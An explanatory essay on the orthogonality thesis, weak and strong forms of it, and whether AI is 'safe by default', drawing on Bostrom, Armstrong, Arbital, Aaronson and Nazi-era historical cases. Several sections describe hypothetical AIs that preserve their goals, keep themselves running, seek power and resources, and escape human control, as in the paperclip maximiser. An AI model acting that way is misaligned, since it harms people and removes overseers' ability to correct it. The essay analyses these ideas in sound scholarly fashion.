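# Weak and strong forms of the orthogonality thesis, and whether AI is safe by default

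## What does it mean to say that intelligence and goals are independent?

The orthogonality thesis says that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). "Orthogonal" comes from geometry, where two axes at right angles let a point move along one without moving along the other. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and holds that nearly every point on it represents an agent that could exist. For example, a brilliant machine could care about human welfare, or about nothing except the decimals of pi.

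This is a claim about which agents are possible, not about which ones people will build or how common any kind of goal will be among them. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply it would be easy to give a very intelligent machine a chosen goal, even for someone who knows how to build the machine. Later writers have used the same name for claims of very different strength, some of which are about likelihood.

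### What "intelligence" means in the thesis

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". In everyday use, people who call someone intelligent often also mean that she is sensible or has good judgement about what is worth doing. Bostrom deliberately leaves this out because he wants to know what a system would do, and a system that plans well can change the world a great deal whether or not philosophers would call it reasonable.

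Bostrom illustrates the point with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures as most people do, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but says the man could still be superb at predicting and planning, and so very intelligent in the sense the thesis uses.

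On the narrow definition of intelligence, the thesis is close to obvious, since a planner takes some goal as given and looks for ways to achieve it. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, a long defence of the thesis, shows how much its plausibility depends on wording. He writes that it sounds plausible that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but it seems ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" designed by humans would accomplish the same task. He would have preferred the word "efficiency" and used "intelligence" only because it was the established term in the field.

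Critics think the definition settles too much in advance. John Danaher (2012), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, calls it "a dubious definitional game". He argues that if Parfit's example works, it works precisely because an agent with great skill at prediction and planning could not stay indifferent to its future Tuesdays. He leaves open whether it works, and says he has no idea whether anyone could create a superintelligent agent with that attitude. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and rejects the separation of intelligence from values altogether, arguing that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That is a reasonable description of evolved minds, but it would take a further argument to show that an artificial system must resemble them in this respect.

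Another objection is to how people use the thesis. The usual argument that AI threatens human existence combines orthogonality with a second premise, that a superintelligent machine would escape human control. Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the two premises rely on different notions of intelligence, instrumental for orthogonality and "general" for loss of control. If so, the premises cannot be combined and the argument is invalid. In a reply, Häggström (2021) accepts that their version of the argument captures an important part of how many researchers think about the risk.

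Bostrom's own writing gives the objection some support. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including "general wisdom". A machine with general wisdom seems like one that might reconsider its goals, but it is not clear that a machine would need that sort of wisdom to escape control. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) use a definition on which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They observe that when two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the one with much more of this ability will typically get its way. Intelligence in this instrumental sense therefore seems to be enough for loss of control. Müller and Cannon deny that this rescues the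 argument, since they hold that at least one of the premises is false once both premises use the same notion of intelligence. To defend that claim, they have to show that a machine could not outmanoeuvre people through skill at planning alone.

### Final goals, instrumental goals and the paperclip maximiser

The thesis concerns only final goals, not instrumental goals, which an agent wants as a means to something else. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to do it, but many people do it because failing to file would cause trouble that interferes with most things they care about.

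The standard example of a strange final goal is the paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom introduced in 2003. It is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, because well-meaning programmers made a mistake. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Factories, energy and raw material are instrumental goals for it, and humans are in danger because they live on top of the raw material. The machine need not hate them. *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate took place, explains that paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because they carry no emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The example is meant to show how far a goal could be from human ones, not to predict what will happen.

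A very intelligent paperclip-making machine might well notice that humans find its project pointless. But it ranks its options by how many paperclips each would lead to, and human opinion about paperclips does not change that number. It would judge changing its own goal in the same way. If it came to want something else, it would make fewer paperclips, so it would rank the change as a bad option. Bostrom points out that the same reasoning would lead a friendly machine to stay friendly, since anyone who really cares about you wants to go on caring about you. He limits the argument to agents with a definite, clearly identified top goal, and doubts that humans have one.

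Agents with different final goals may still want many of the same means, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. A machine that computes pi and a machine that makes paperclips would both do better if they kept running, kept their present goals, improved their own thinking and technology, and had more resources. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then, if it had nothing better to do, go on gathering resources to keep rechecking the count. This convergence makes a harmless-sounding goal dangerous, because people need those resources too. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats most of these means as forms of power and finds at least an element of truth in the idea that agents with most final goals would seek it. He also finds that this idea may predict less than its proponents hope, because it is often impossible to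 say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goal.

Bostrom draws support for the thesis from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that belief alone never moves anyone to act. Someone who believes that the kettle has boiled gets up only if she also wants tea, or something else that getting up would bring. On this view, new knowledge, including knowledge about what is good, changes what an agent does only through desires the agent already has. This answers the objection that great intelligence would bring true beliefs about right and wrong, and that these beliefs would then motivate the agent to act on them. Bostrom does not rest the thesis on Hume, however, and he has separate replies for readers who think that some moral beliefs do motivate.

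### The exceptions that defenders concede

Nobody defends the thesis without exceptions. Bostrom lists a few "weak constraints". A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. To count as having a goal, an agent must also connect it to its decision-making, which takes some processing power. And an agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long if it can modify itself.

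Armstrong says more bluntly that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". His first counterexample is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. A Gödel statement is, roughly, a true sentence that a given formal reasoner cannot prove, so the statement this agent wants to prove changes whenever the agent becomes more intelligent. Other goals refer to intelligence indirectly, such as wanting to impress people who want the agent to be less efficient. Finally, an agent could not function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale if its goal took five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to consult.

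Armstrong sets all of these aside and defends a narrower thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He makes no claim about how an agent's goals and intelligence might change together over its lifetime. For machines that people could build, he defends an even weaker thesis, that high intelligence places extremely little constraint on their possible final goals.

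These concessions seem to weaken the thesis little where it matters for safety. Wanting paperclips, or wanting to rule a country, passes both of Armstrong's filters. But Danaher fairly asks whether, if some goals are incompatible with very low intelligence, others might be incompatible with very high intelligence. The exceptions conceded for very high intelligence all involve goals that refer to intelligence or overwhelm the agent. Anyone who thinks such intelligence also rules out cruel or trivial goals needs a separate argument, and such arguments usually come from moral philosophy.

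### The expectation that the thesis was meant to rebut

The orthogonality thesis was meant to counter the expectation that a smart enough machine will be good whatever its design. Armstrong worried that readers might find the thesis too obvious to need defending, but he noted that the opposite view is "a surprisingly common one". He cites A. Kornai, who started from the moral philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of other agents. He also cites M. R. Waser, who held that certain moralities act as attractors, so that any AI would drift towards them given some mild initial constraints. Everitt and colleagues describe a simpler, popular version of this view, in which a highly intelligent machine will realise that making paperclips is dumb and turn to something more worthwhile, such as art or human happiness.

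Bostrom concludes only that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share the values people associate with wisdom, such as scientific curiosity and benevolent concern for others. He allows that designers might build one that values human welfare, though he thinks one devoted to calculating the decimals of pi would probably be technically easier. In 2003 he wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning, but that its motivations would be up to its designers.

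For those people, according to Armstrong, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone will not produce good goals. A real team uses specific methods and aims at a narrow target in the space of possible goals, and the thesis does not help predict how often such a team will hit that target. Tarsney gives orthogonality a similarly limited role in the argument for catastrophic risk. That argument also needs the claim that giving a machine the right goals is hard, or at least that it is hard to be confident of success before the machine is in use, and Tarsney is not sure that it will be hard.

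### Three things that "safe by default" could mean

People often phrase the remaining question as whether AI is "safe by default". The phrase covers at least three claims, and evidence for one may give little support to another.

One claim is that AI is safe however people build it. On this view, intelligence produces good conduct by itself, whatever the training data or the designers' intentions. Bostrom and Armstrong were arguing against this claim, and it is the only one of the three that the orthogonality thesis contradicts. The claim is false if a highly intelligent agent with harmful goals is even possible.

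A second claim is that AI is safe under ordinary commercial training. On this view, companies that simply try to make useful products will end up with harmless ones, because customers do not want products that hurt them or ignore their instructions. This claim is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. Decker comes close to it in *AI Alignment is the Default*, where he describes alignment research, the effort to make AI systems want what people want them to want, as simply part of making systems more capable by patching particular bugs. He compares it to aviation, where engineers have no grand theory of why planes crash and fix small problems one after another. But the comparison fits poorly with the word "default", because engineers who work out why a plane crashed and then change the design are doing safety work.

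The last claim is that AI is safe given the safety work that developers now do. Much of the optimism called "safe by default" takes this form. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) reports on conversations between the research group AI Impacts and five researchers who were relatively optimistic about advanced AI. Several of them expected AI to develop gradually and developers to fix problems as they found them, so their "default" included a good deal of deliberate safety work. One of the five, Rohin Shah, now leads the safety and alignment team for advanced AI at Google DeepMind. In an interview with Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, he said that he knows of "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will by default end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's, but that the arguments are suggestive enough to justify significant effort to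 prevent that outcome. He also said that his company tests every model before launch for things like a willingness to help write suicide notes or incite violence, and does not release a model that does badly enough.

Strictly speaking, something is safe by default only if it is harmless without any effort to make it so. That description fits the first two claims. Safety that comes from safety work depends on how much of that work people do and whether they keep doing it. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says the risk seems to him "very elastic to how much people try". According to the same article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies will not deliver it without regulation.

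In practice the line between commercial training and safety work is blurred, since a company that trains a chatbot not to encourage violence is protecting both the public and its sales. The distinction still matters for interpreting the evidence. The blogger agarriga, in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, argues from the observation that present systems are "really nice and somewhat naive". Because developers trained those systems to be nice, their niceness is some evidence that present methods work on present systems, weaker evidence about what commercial training would produce without the safety work, and almost no evidence that intelligence makes a machine good.

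## What exactly do the weak and strong forms claim?

The weak form is the claim that not every highly intelligent agent is benevolent, and the strong form is the claim that none is. The weak form does not imply the strong form, and the strong form contradicts the orthogonality thesis.

### From "not all" to "none"

Both claims are about all possible agents, whether or not anyone ever builds them. Finding one possible agent that is highly intelligent and not benevolent would prove the weak form. Proving the strong form would require showing that every possible agent of high intelligence lacks benevolence, and a single possible exception would refute it.

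The weak form denies the optimistic claim that all highly intelligent agents are benevolent. In traditional logic, "all" and "none" are contraries, so they cannot both be true but can both be false (assuming that some highly intelligent agents exist). Refuting "all" therefore does not establish "none", just as learning that not every wild mushroom is edible does not show that every one is poisonous. If the weak form is true, it could be that no highly intelligent agents are benevolent, or that some are and some are not.

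Evidence for the weak form can also make the strong form a little more likely, because it rules out a competing view. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to "all highly intelligent agents are benevolent", 60% to "some are and some are not", and 10% to "none are", which is the strong form. If she then becomes certain that "all" is false and learns nothing else, her other probabilities rise in proportion, to about 86% for the mixed view and 14% for the strong form. The mixed view is still six times as likely as the strong form.

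"Not benevolent" also includes indifference, which isn't always harmful. The paperclip maximiser harms people out of indifference, but an equally indifferent machine that wanted nothing people need would do no harm. For questions of safety, it is therefore clearer to state the weak form in terms of harmful goals, meaning goals that would hurt people if a capable agent pursued them. Taken literally, even the strong form would imply only that no highly intelligent agent cares about us, not that every such agent is dangerous.

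### Why the strong form contradicts the thesis

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. In the weak form, this means a superintelligence could have the goal of making paperclips. It could equally have the goal of promoting human welfare, but the strong form is the claim that such a benevolent superintelligence is impossible. The strong form therefore implies that high intelligence severely restricts what an agent can want, which contradicts the thesis.

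The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says in Arbital's reference page *Orthogonality Thesis* that some possible minds would make paperclips and others would be nice. He contrasts the thesis with "inevitablist" theses, on which every AI ends up with the same goal however people design it. One example is the claim that any AI will come to pursue only its own survival. Another is the claim that an AI built to make paperclips would reflect on its goal, reject it as stupid and decide to value all sapient life. The first claim would make the strong form true and the second would make the optimistic view true, but the orthogonality thesis is incompatible with both.

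Yudkowsky thinks the thesis matters because it supports two practical premises, that it is possible to build a nice AI and that it is possible to fail, in which case the AI will not decide to be nice on its own. The strong form would contradict the first premise. If no superintelligence could be benevolent, trying to make one benevolent would be pointless, and the only safe course would be not to build one.

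One argument on the same page, whatever its force, cannot support the weak form without also undermining the strong form. Suppose a million bits are enough to describe any mind, so that there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds. Then a claim that some mind has a certain property has that many chances to be true, and a claim that no mind has it has that many chances to be false. If the property is "highly intelligent with harmful goals", the argument favours the weak form. If it is "highly intelligent and benevolent", the argument counts against the strong form. Yudkowsky admits that the argument is very generic, since it would apply to any property. A critic in the discussion beneath the page compares it to inferring that some integer must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many integers.

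The contradiction disappears when the strong form is about the machines people will actually build. A pessimist can accept that a benevolent superintelligence is possible and still expect every method within human reach to produce something else. Arbital uses the term "pragmatic inevitability" for claims of this general kind, which say that almost all humanly feasible methods of development lead to an agent that behaves as if it had one particular goal. The thesis neither supports nor excludes such a claim; establishing it would require evidence about the methods.

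### Who defends the strong form?

Hardly anyone explicitly asserts the strong form. It is mostly an interpretation that other people give the orthogonality thesis, and the thesis's defenders reject it. Bostrom concludes that a superintelligence devoted to calculating decimals of pi is "no less possible" than one that values human welfare, which presupposes that both are possible.

The writers who come closest to the strong form are opponents of the thesis. For example, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a population of competing AIs in which one spends nothing on useless paperclips. Over time it becomes much better at existing than the others and displaces them. On this view, giving an AI an initial goal is like balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stay up for a long time, but eventually a small disturbance will knock it over,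 and it will not right itself.

If every AI eventually cared only about its own existence, none would then be benevolent. But in this account the cause is competition, not intelligence. The essay gives no reason why an AI without rivals, or one early in the process, could not be kind. It also says natural selection gave humans "a strong sense of morality", which it treats as a cover for the goal of propagation. Even on that view, selection has produced at least one intelligent species whose members often care about each other.

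*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) starts from a similar idea but reaches a more careful conclusion. It predicts that agents which survive, compete and improve themselves will converge on pursuing intelligence itself, rather than paperclips or human morality. It says this does not guarantee that they will be compatible with humans. The essay concedes that strange minds are possible, so its claim is only about which goals tend to prevail.

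A third view that comes close is from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. According to Arbital, he gives significant probability, though not the highest, to the hypothesis that only some goals can remain stable in a powerful AI that reflects on itself, and that human-friendly goals may not be among them. One possible reason is that an AI retraining parts of itself may be able to supervise only goals that depend directly on its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and human flourishing is not such a goal. If this hypothesis is right, something like the strong form would be true of powerful AIs.

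In the discussion beneath the page, Christiano adds that most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news. If there were goals a superintelligence couldn't have, it seems to him that human values are much more likely to be among them than paperclip maximizing. The thesis rules out both a world in which every superintelligence becomes kind and a world in which none can be. Anyone who hopes to show that AI is safe by refuting it would therefore also have to show that intelligence favors kind goals rather than excluding them.

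### Other claims that people call "weak" and "strong"

Yudkowsky uses "weak" and "strong" for a different distinction. His weak form says that for any tractable goal, meaning one that someone could work out how to achieve, there is a possible agent that pursues it. His strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, complicated or defective. In his words, "the agent is as tractable as the goal". "The no-extra-difficulty claim" would be a clearer name, because the strong form does not imply that intelligence rules out benevolence. It is even encouraging for anyone who wants a kind machine, since if we could work out how to be nice to people when someone paid us enough, a machine that simply wanted to be nice would need no special complications either.

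Arbital explains the claim with a story about aliens who offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual difficulty making many paperclips, and they would still remember to harvest food. They would have to work out how many paperclips each plan would yield and look for one that yields many. A machine that wants paperclips for their own sake has to answer the same questions, so it could be at least as good at making them as an equally intelligent agent that does it for pay. The claim would be false if the machine could keep its goal only by failing to notice how pointless paperclips are, and if that blind spot also made it a worse planner.

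The claim allows for goals that are hard or impossible to achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, but not for goals that are hard for an agent to keep. If an agent found it unusually hard to design a successor that still wanted paperclips, Yudkowsky would count this as evidence against orthogonality. He includes this condition so that the claim is about how minds work and isn't true by definition.

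In the discussion, Yudkowsky proposes allowing a small efficiency gap, so that orthogonality is true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about equal to it in technology. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, on which the gap shrinks towards zero as agents become more sophisticated. He thinks 99% confidence in the thesis is far too high even if it required only 50% efficiency, though he would call that version very likely.

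He also estimates how much a small gap would matter if the human-friendly AI were the less productive one. In his model, two projects race to take over the world and the more productive one wins. Each project's productivity follows a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of a factor of two. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between the two projects has a standard deviation of about 0.98, and a 5% handicap shifts it by about 0.05, so the handicapped project still wins about 48% of the time. Christiano calls this loss "regrettable but far from catastrophic", though he notes that the disadvantage grows if the randomness averages out over time or if more projects compete. On this model, a slight failure of the no-extra-difficulty claim would not matter much for safety.

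Another distinction concerns the agent's environment. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, find an ambiguity in Bostrom's statement that intelligence and goals "can freely vary". In their weak version, more or less any pair of an intelligence level and a final goal is compatible in at least one environment, while in their strong version it is compatible in every environment. Their counterexamples, in which an AI changes its goals because of how other powerful agents will treat it, challenge only the strong version. They accept the full thesis for an AI that is by far the most powerful agent in its environment.

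People also confuse the claims that a superintelligence with harmful goals is possible, that there is a substantial chance of one, and that one is almost certain. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* similarly distinguishes "logical orthogonality" from "empirical orthogonality". Logical orthogonality is the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximiser exists somewhere among all possible minds. Empirical orthogonality is the claim that arbitrary goals remain a plausible end point after realistic training, selection, self-modification and competition. The essay accepts the logical claim and rejects the empirical one.

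| Version | What it claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak form | A highly intelligent agent with harmful goals is possible | Proof that high intelligence always excludes harmful goals |
| Strong form | No highly intelligent agent is benevolent | One possible superintelligence that is benevolent |
| Orthogonality thesis (Bostrom) | Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal | A broad class of goals that high intelligence rules out |
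| "Weak" in Arbital | For any tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it | A tractable goal that no agent could have |
| "Strong" in Arbital, the no-extra-difficulty claim | That agent needs no added complexity or defect | A tractable goal that only a handicapped agent could keep |
| "Weak" in Miller and colleagues | More or less any pair of intelligence level and goal is compatible in some environment | Many pairs that are incompatible everywhere |
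| "Strong" in Miller and colleagues | More or less any pair is compatible in every environment | An environment that makes intelligent agents give up many goals |
| "Empirical" in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* | Arbitrary goals remain plausible after realistic training and competition | Evidence that these pressures push goals in one direction |
| No-correlation claim | Learning how intelligent an agent is tells you nothing about its goals | A reliable link between intelligence and goals, in either direction |
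| Default-danger claim | Advanced AI built with present methods will probably have harmful goals unless something new is done | Good evidence that present methods usually produce harmless goals |
| Near-certainty claim | Advanced AI will almost certainly have harmful goals | Good evidence of a substantial chance that it will not |

Because the labels overlap, two people can agree that "strong orthogonality" is false but mean different things. One may mean that a benevolent superintelligence is possible, while the other may mean that competition would erode any goal, including a benevolent one.

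### What a zero correlation would show

The word "orthogonal" is easy to read statistically, since statisticians often use it for uncorrelated variables. Armstrong's abstract is consistent with that reading. He describes Bostrom's thesis as the idea that intelligence levels and final goals "are independent of each other", though he then says he will argue for a narrower version. Some critics have the statistical reading in mind. For example, *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objecting to a "practical version" of the thesis.

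The thesis does not imply the no-correlation claim, because every combination can be possible while some are much more common than others. A book of almost any length could be about almost any subject, but a 1,200-page book is probably not a collection of jokes. Bostrom writes that we can predict a machine's goal from what its designers want it to be, if they are competent, and that a machine copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives. His claim that simple goals are easier to build than human-like ones is also about which goals are more likely, and it does not follow from the thesis.

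Even if the no-correlation claim were true, we could infer nothing from it about how dangerous AI is. In an invented example, we count how many of 100 weaker AI systems and how many of 100 stronger ones have benign goals. The correlation is between being a stronger system and having benign goals, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Benign among 100 weaker systems | Benign among 100 stronger systems | Correlation | Most of the stronger systems are |
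|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 0 | benign |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | harmful |
| 99 | 90 | −0.20 | benign |
| 10 | 40 | 0.35 | harmful |

Suppose that 90 systems in each group are benign. The stronger systems are then as likely to be benign as the weaker ones, so the no-correlation claim holds. The weak form also holds because ten of the stronger systems are harmful, but the strong form is false because 90 are benign. If people built these systems with present methods and no new precautions, the default-danger claim is also false.

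Now suppose only ten systems in each group are benign. The correlation is still zero, the weak form still holds, and the strong form is still false, since ten of the stronger systems are benign. But the default-danger claim is now true. The two cases differ only in the share of benign systems, which a correlation does not measure. Both are compatible with the orthogonality thesis, but neither could prove it, because a sample of two hundred systems is weak evidence about the full range of goals an agent could have.

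The other two rows show that a correlation can be misleading about whether most of the stronger systems are safe. If 99 of 100 weaker systems are benign and 90 of 100 stronger ones are, greater strength goes with worse goals, yet most of the stronger systems are harmless. If the figures are 10 and 40 instead, most of the stronger systems are harmful even though greater strength goes with better goals. Finding that more capable systems tend to have better goals would therefore refute the no-correlation claim without showing that capable systems are safe.

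The claim that most systems are benign is also less reassuring than it sounds. If ten stronger systems go into use, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 65%. Whether that risk is tolerable depends on how much damage one system can do.

People who argue from zero correlation to near-certain disaster usually also assume that an AI's goals are like a random draw from all possible goals. Only a tiny fraction of possible goals would allow humans to survive, so a random draw would almost certainly be fatal. In the example, this means setting the number of benign systems near zero in both groups. The no-correlation claim does not justify that number, and developers do not choose goals at random. They might still fail to give an AI the goals they intend most of the time, but that is a claim about their methods, and anyone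 arguing that AI is dangerous by default has to establish it separately.

### The charge of equivocation

Critics complain that advocates of the thesis defend a modest claim and then rely on a bolder one. A commenter on Arbital says that orthogonality can be "true-but-useless" when people are defending it and "useful-but-implausible" when they draw conclusions from it, and that they may not notice the switch. Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey argument. Here the switch is from "a superintelligence could want anything" to "a superintelligence will probably want something terrible". Nearly everyone in the debate grants the first claim, but the second needs its own evidence.

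The commenter's own objection is about which goals the thesis covers. A powerful agent could hardly have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and defenders say that such preferences do not count as goals. But a better understanding of intelligence might exclude other goals too. The commenter thinks the thesis is probably false if it covers every goal that our present understanding leaves open. If it covers only the goals that powerful agents can in fact have, it is a tautology and distracts from the interesting question of what those goals are.

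The reply in the same discussion is that excluding circular preferences does not affect the arguments that rely on orthogonality. A friendly superintelligence and a paperclip maximiser should both still be possible. This seems to answer the charge of tautology, since the claim that both could exist is substantive. It does not answer the complaint about usefulness, because a developer who knows that both are possible still does not know which one a given training method is likely to produce.

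*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that the paperclip maximiser illustrates the modest point that intelligence does not guarantee human values, but also leads people to assume that a machine could reflect and improve itself indefinitely without ever losing a trivial goal. The objection is fair, because a thought experiment that stipulates a stable goal cannot be evidence that goals are stable. But the danger does not depend on the goal being trivial. The author grants that a machine devoted to increasing its own intelligence could be indifferent to whether people survive, and that a less reflective system could do enormous damage before it mattered whether its goal would last.

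The main statements of the thesis mostly do not claim that intelligence is unrelated to goals. Bostrom's footnote limits the thesis to what is logically possible, and the two practical premises on Arbital are also about possibility. But the word "independent" and the image of axes at right angles easily suggest that claim, and a reader who remembers the image and forgets the footnote will think the thesis makes it. There is little evidence on how often this happens.

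Defenders can also reply that the modest claim is useful because it corrects the mistaken expectation that a smart enough machine will be good whatever its design. Armstrong says in a note that he would count his paper a success if it forced people who expect this to give positive arguments for it instead of treating it as the default. Correcting the mistake can change what people do even without any estimate of likelihood. Someone who thinks all wild mushrooms are edible has no reason to check the ones he picks. Learning that some are poisonous gives him a reason, though he would need to know how common they are before deciding how much trouble to take.

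The belief that capable AI systems automatically adopt human-friendly goals needs more correcting among some audiences than others. According to Arbital, nobody familiar with the more advanced arguments is known to hold it. Armstrong wrote mainly for philosophers, not AI programmers.

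## Do capable people who commit atrocities prove the weak form?

A common argument for the weak form is that some highly capable people have committed atrocities. This shows that intelligence within the human range does not guarantee kindness, but it is much weaker evidence about machines that think far better than any human. It also gives no estimate of how likely such machines are to be harmful.

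### How the argument works

Some highly intelligent people have pursued goals that did enormous harm, so high intelligence does not guarantee benevolence. One well-established case is enough to show this.

By the same logic, one person who is both brilliant and kind refutes the strong form, and most readers can probably think of one. Anyone who cites clever murderers to argue that no superintelligence could care about people is ignoring equally good counterexamples.

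A case supports the weak form only if the person was highly intelligent and had a harmful goal. Both conditions are hard to establish, because the usual evidence for intelligence is education, an indirect measure, and historians disagree about what the perpetrators wanted.

### The education of the perpetrators

On 20 January 1942, fifteen senior German officials met at a villa on Lake Wannsee in Berlin to discuss what the Nazis called the "Final Solution", the murder of Europe's Jews. The historians Jasch and Kreutzmüller write in *The Participants* that ten of the fifteen had been to university and eight had doctorates. They add that a doctorate in law or philosophy was considerably easier to get in the 1920s than it is today. One of the fifteen, the Gestapo chief Heinrich Müller, had not finished secondary school.

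International March of the Living's *Marking 84 Years Since Wannsee* gives the share of Wannsee attendees with PhDs or advanced law degrees as "almost half", but eight of fifteen is just over half. The organisation's chief executive concludes that education "is not enough", which is the weak form applied to schooling. The corrected figure supports that conclusion equally well.

The other standard example is the leaders of the Einsatzgruppen, mobile units that followed the German army into the Soviet Union in 1941 and shot Jews in mass executions. The United States charged 24 of them at Nuremberg, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's encyclopedia entry *Subsequent Nuremberg Proceedings, Case #9, The Einsatzgruppen Case*. The court convicted 22 officers, 20 of war crimes and two of a lesser charge. The museum puts the number of victims in the case at more than one million.

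The judges wrote in their judgment, reproduced on the history website PHDN, that every defendant had considerable schooling. Eight were lawyers, and the others included a university professor, a dentist, an art expert, an opera singer and a former clergyman. The judges concluded that a lack of formal education could not explain what these men had done.

But the prosecution had chosen the defendants partly for their education. In *Preparing for Trial*, the chief prosecutor, Ferencz, recalls that about 3,000 men had served in the Einsatzgruppen and that the dock had only 24 seats. He decided to charge no enlisted men and went after the highest-ranking officers and "the most educated killers we could lay our hands on". One of them was Otto Rasch, who had two doctorates and had commanded a unit that reported killing 33,771 Jews in two days at Babi Yar, a ravine near Kyiv.

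This selection does not undermine the weak form, which needs only one sound case. But it means we can learn very little from the defendants' schooling about the other 3,000 men, or about whether educated people were more or less willing to kill. The Wannsee figures have a similar limitation, because the leaders of any modern state are better educated than the people they govern. Suppose half of a country's senior officials have doctorates. About half the officials at a meeting would then have doctorates whether they met to discuss railways or genocide, so the figure would only reflect how the state recruits its officials.

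Men with little education also took part in the killing. Reserve Police Battalion 101, which shot Jews in occupied Poland, was largely working class, according to the historian Christopher Browning's research (summarized in Taylor, *From Weimar to Nuremberg*, 2006).

An intelligence test is more direct evidence of intelligence than a diploma. Gustave Gilbert, an American psychologist at the earlier Nuremberg trial of the main Nazi leaders, tested the defendants, and most scored well above average. But these men had also risen to the top of a state, so their scores, like the Wannsee doctorates, help to show that clever people can serve a murderous regime but are no guide to how many would.

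### Aaronson's reply

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson resists the conclusion that people often draw from such cases. He published *Why am I not terrified of AI?* in 2023, during a year at OpenAI working on safety. In the essay, he rejects what he calls the "practical version" of the orthogonality thesis and says that at most he believes in "the Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

He accepts that a superintelligence could care about nothing except paperclips. He compares it to people with an IQ of 180 who have mastered philosophy, literature and science but now care mostly about heroin. He argues that this combination is unusual, and that when intelligence and goals diverge this much, there has normally been "some effort spent prying them apart".

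Statisticians can represent a correlation as the cosine of the angle between two arrows, so 90 degrees means a correlation of zero, 80 degrees about 0.17, and 60 degrees 0.5. Aaronson gives no number, but a "pretty large" angle suggests a weak tendency for more intelligent agents to have better goals. This would contradict the no-correlation claim but not the weak form, because a weak tendency allows plenty of exceptions.

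Aaronson's main historical claim is that the Nazis with PhDs and prestigious professorships were mostly "mediocrities" who resented first-rate colleagues, such as the physicist Max Planck and the mathematician David Hilbert, and that these colleagues thought Hitler's ideology contemptible. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions. He also mentions the philosopher Martin Heidegger and the literary theorist Paul de Man, but says they are exactly the sort of thinkers he would have expected to become Nazis.

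Even if this is right, it doesn't refute the weak form. A mediocre professor is usually much more intelligent than most people, and Aaronson concedes there were exceptions even among the best. Whether Heisenberg and Jordan are good examples depends on how far they shared the regime's aims, which he does not discuss. One of his readers offers other examples, including Fritz Haber, the chemist who turned chlorine into a weapon for the German army in the First World War, and the Nazi engineers whose rockets were built by concentration camp prisoners.

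The claim about mediocrity is suggestive but weak evidence for a correlation, because Aaronson relies on well-known names and does not compare how often first-rate and second-rate academics supported Hitler. The claim may also be partly circular. Many of Heidegger's admirers would call him one of the twentieth century's great philosophers, so counting him as a poor thinker may make the pattern look neater than it was.

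Aaronson calls the Second World War a "civilization-scale test of the Orthogonality Thesis". He thinks the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted smarter and more thoughtful people. He lists scientists and mathematicians who built the Allies' weapons and broke the Axis codes, including John von Neumann, Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing, and adds that the Allies had the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Karl Popper.

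The philosopher Leonard Dung writes in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024) that most outstanding researchers quickly left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, unlike large parts of the German population. He thinks this makes it look as though their intellectual ability also gave them moral insight.

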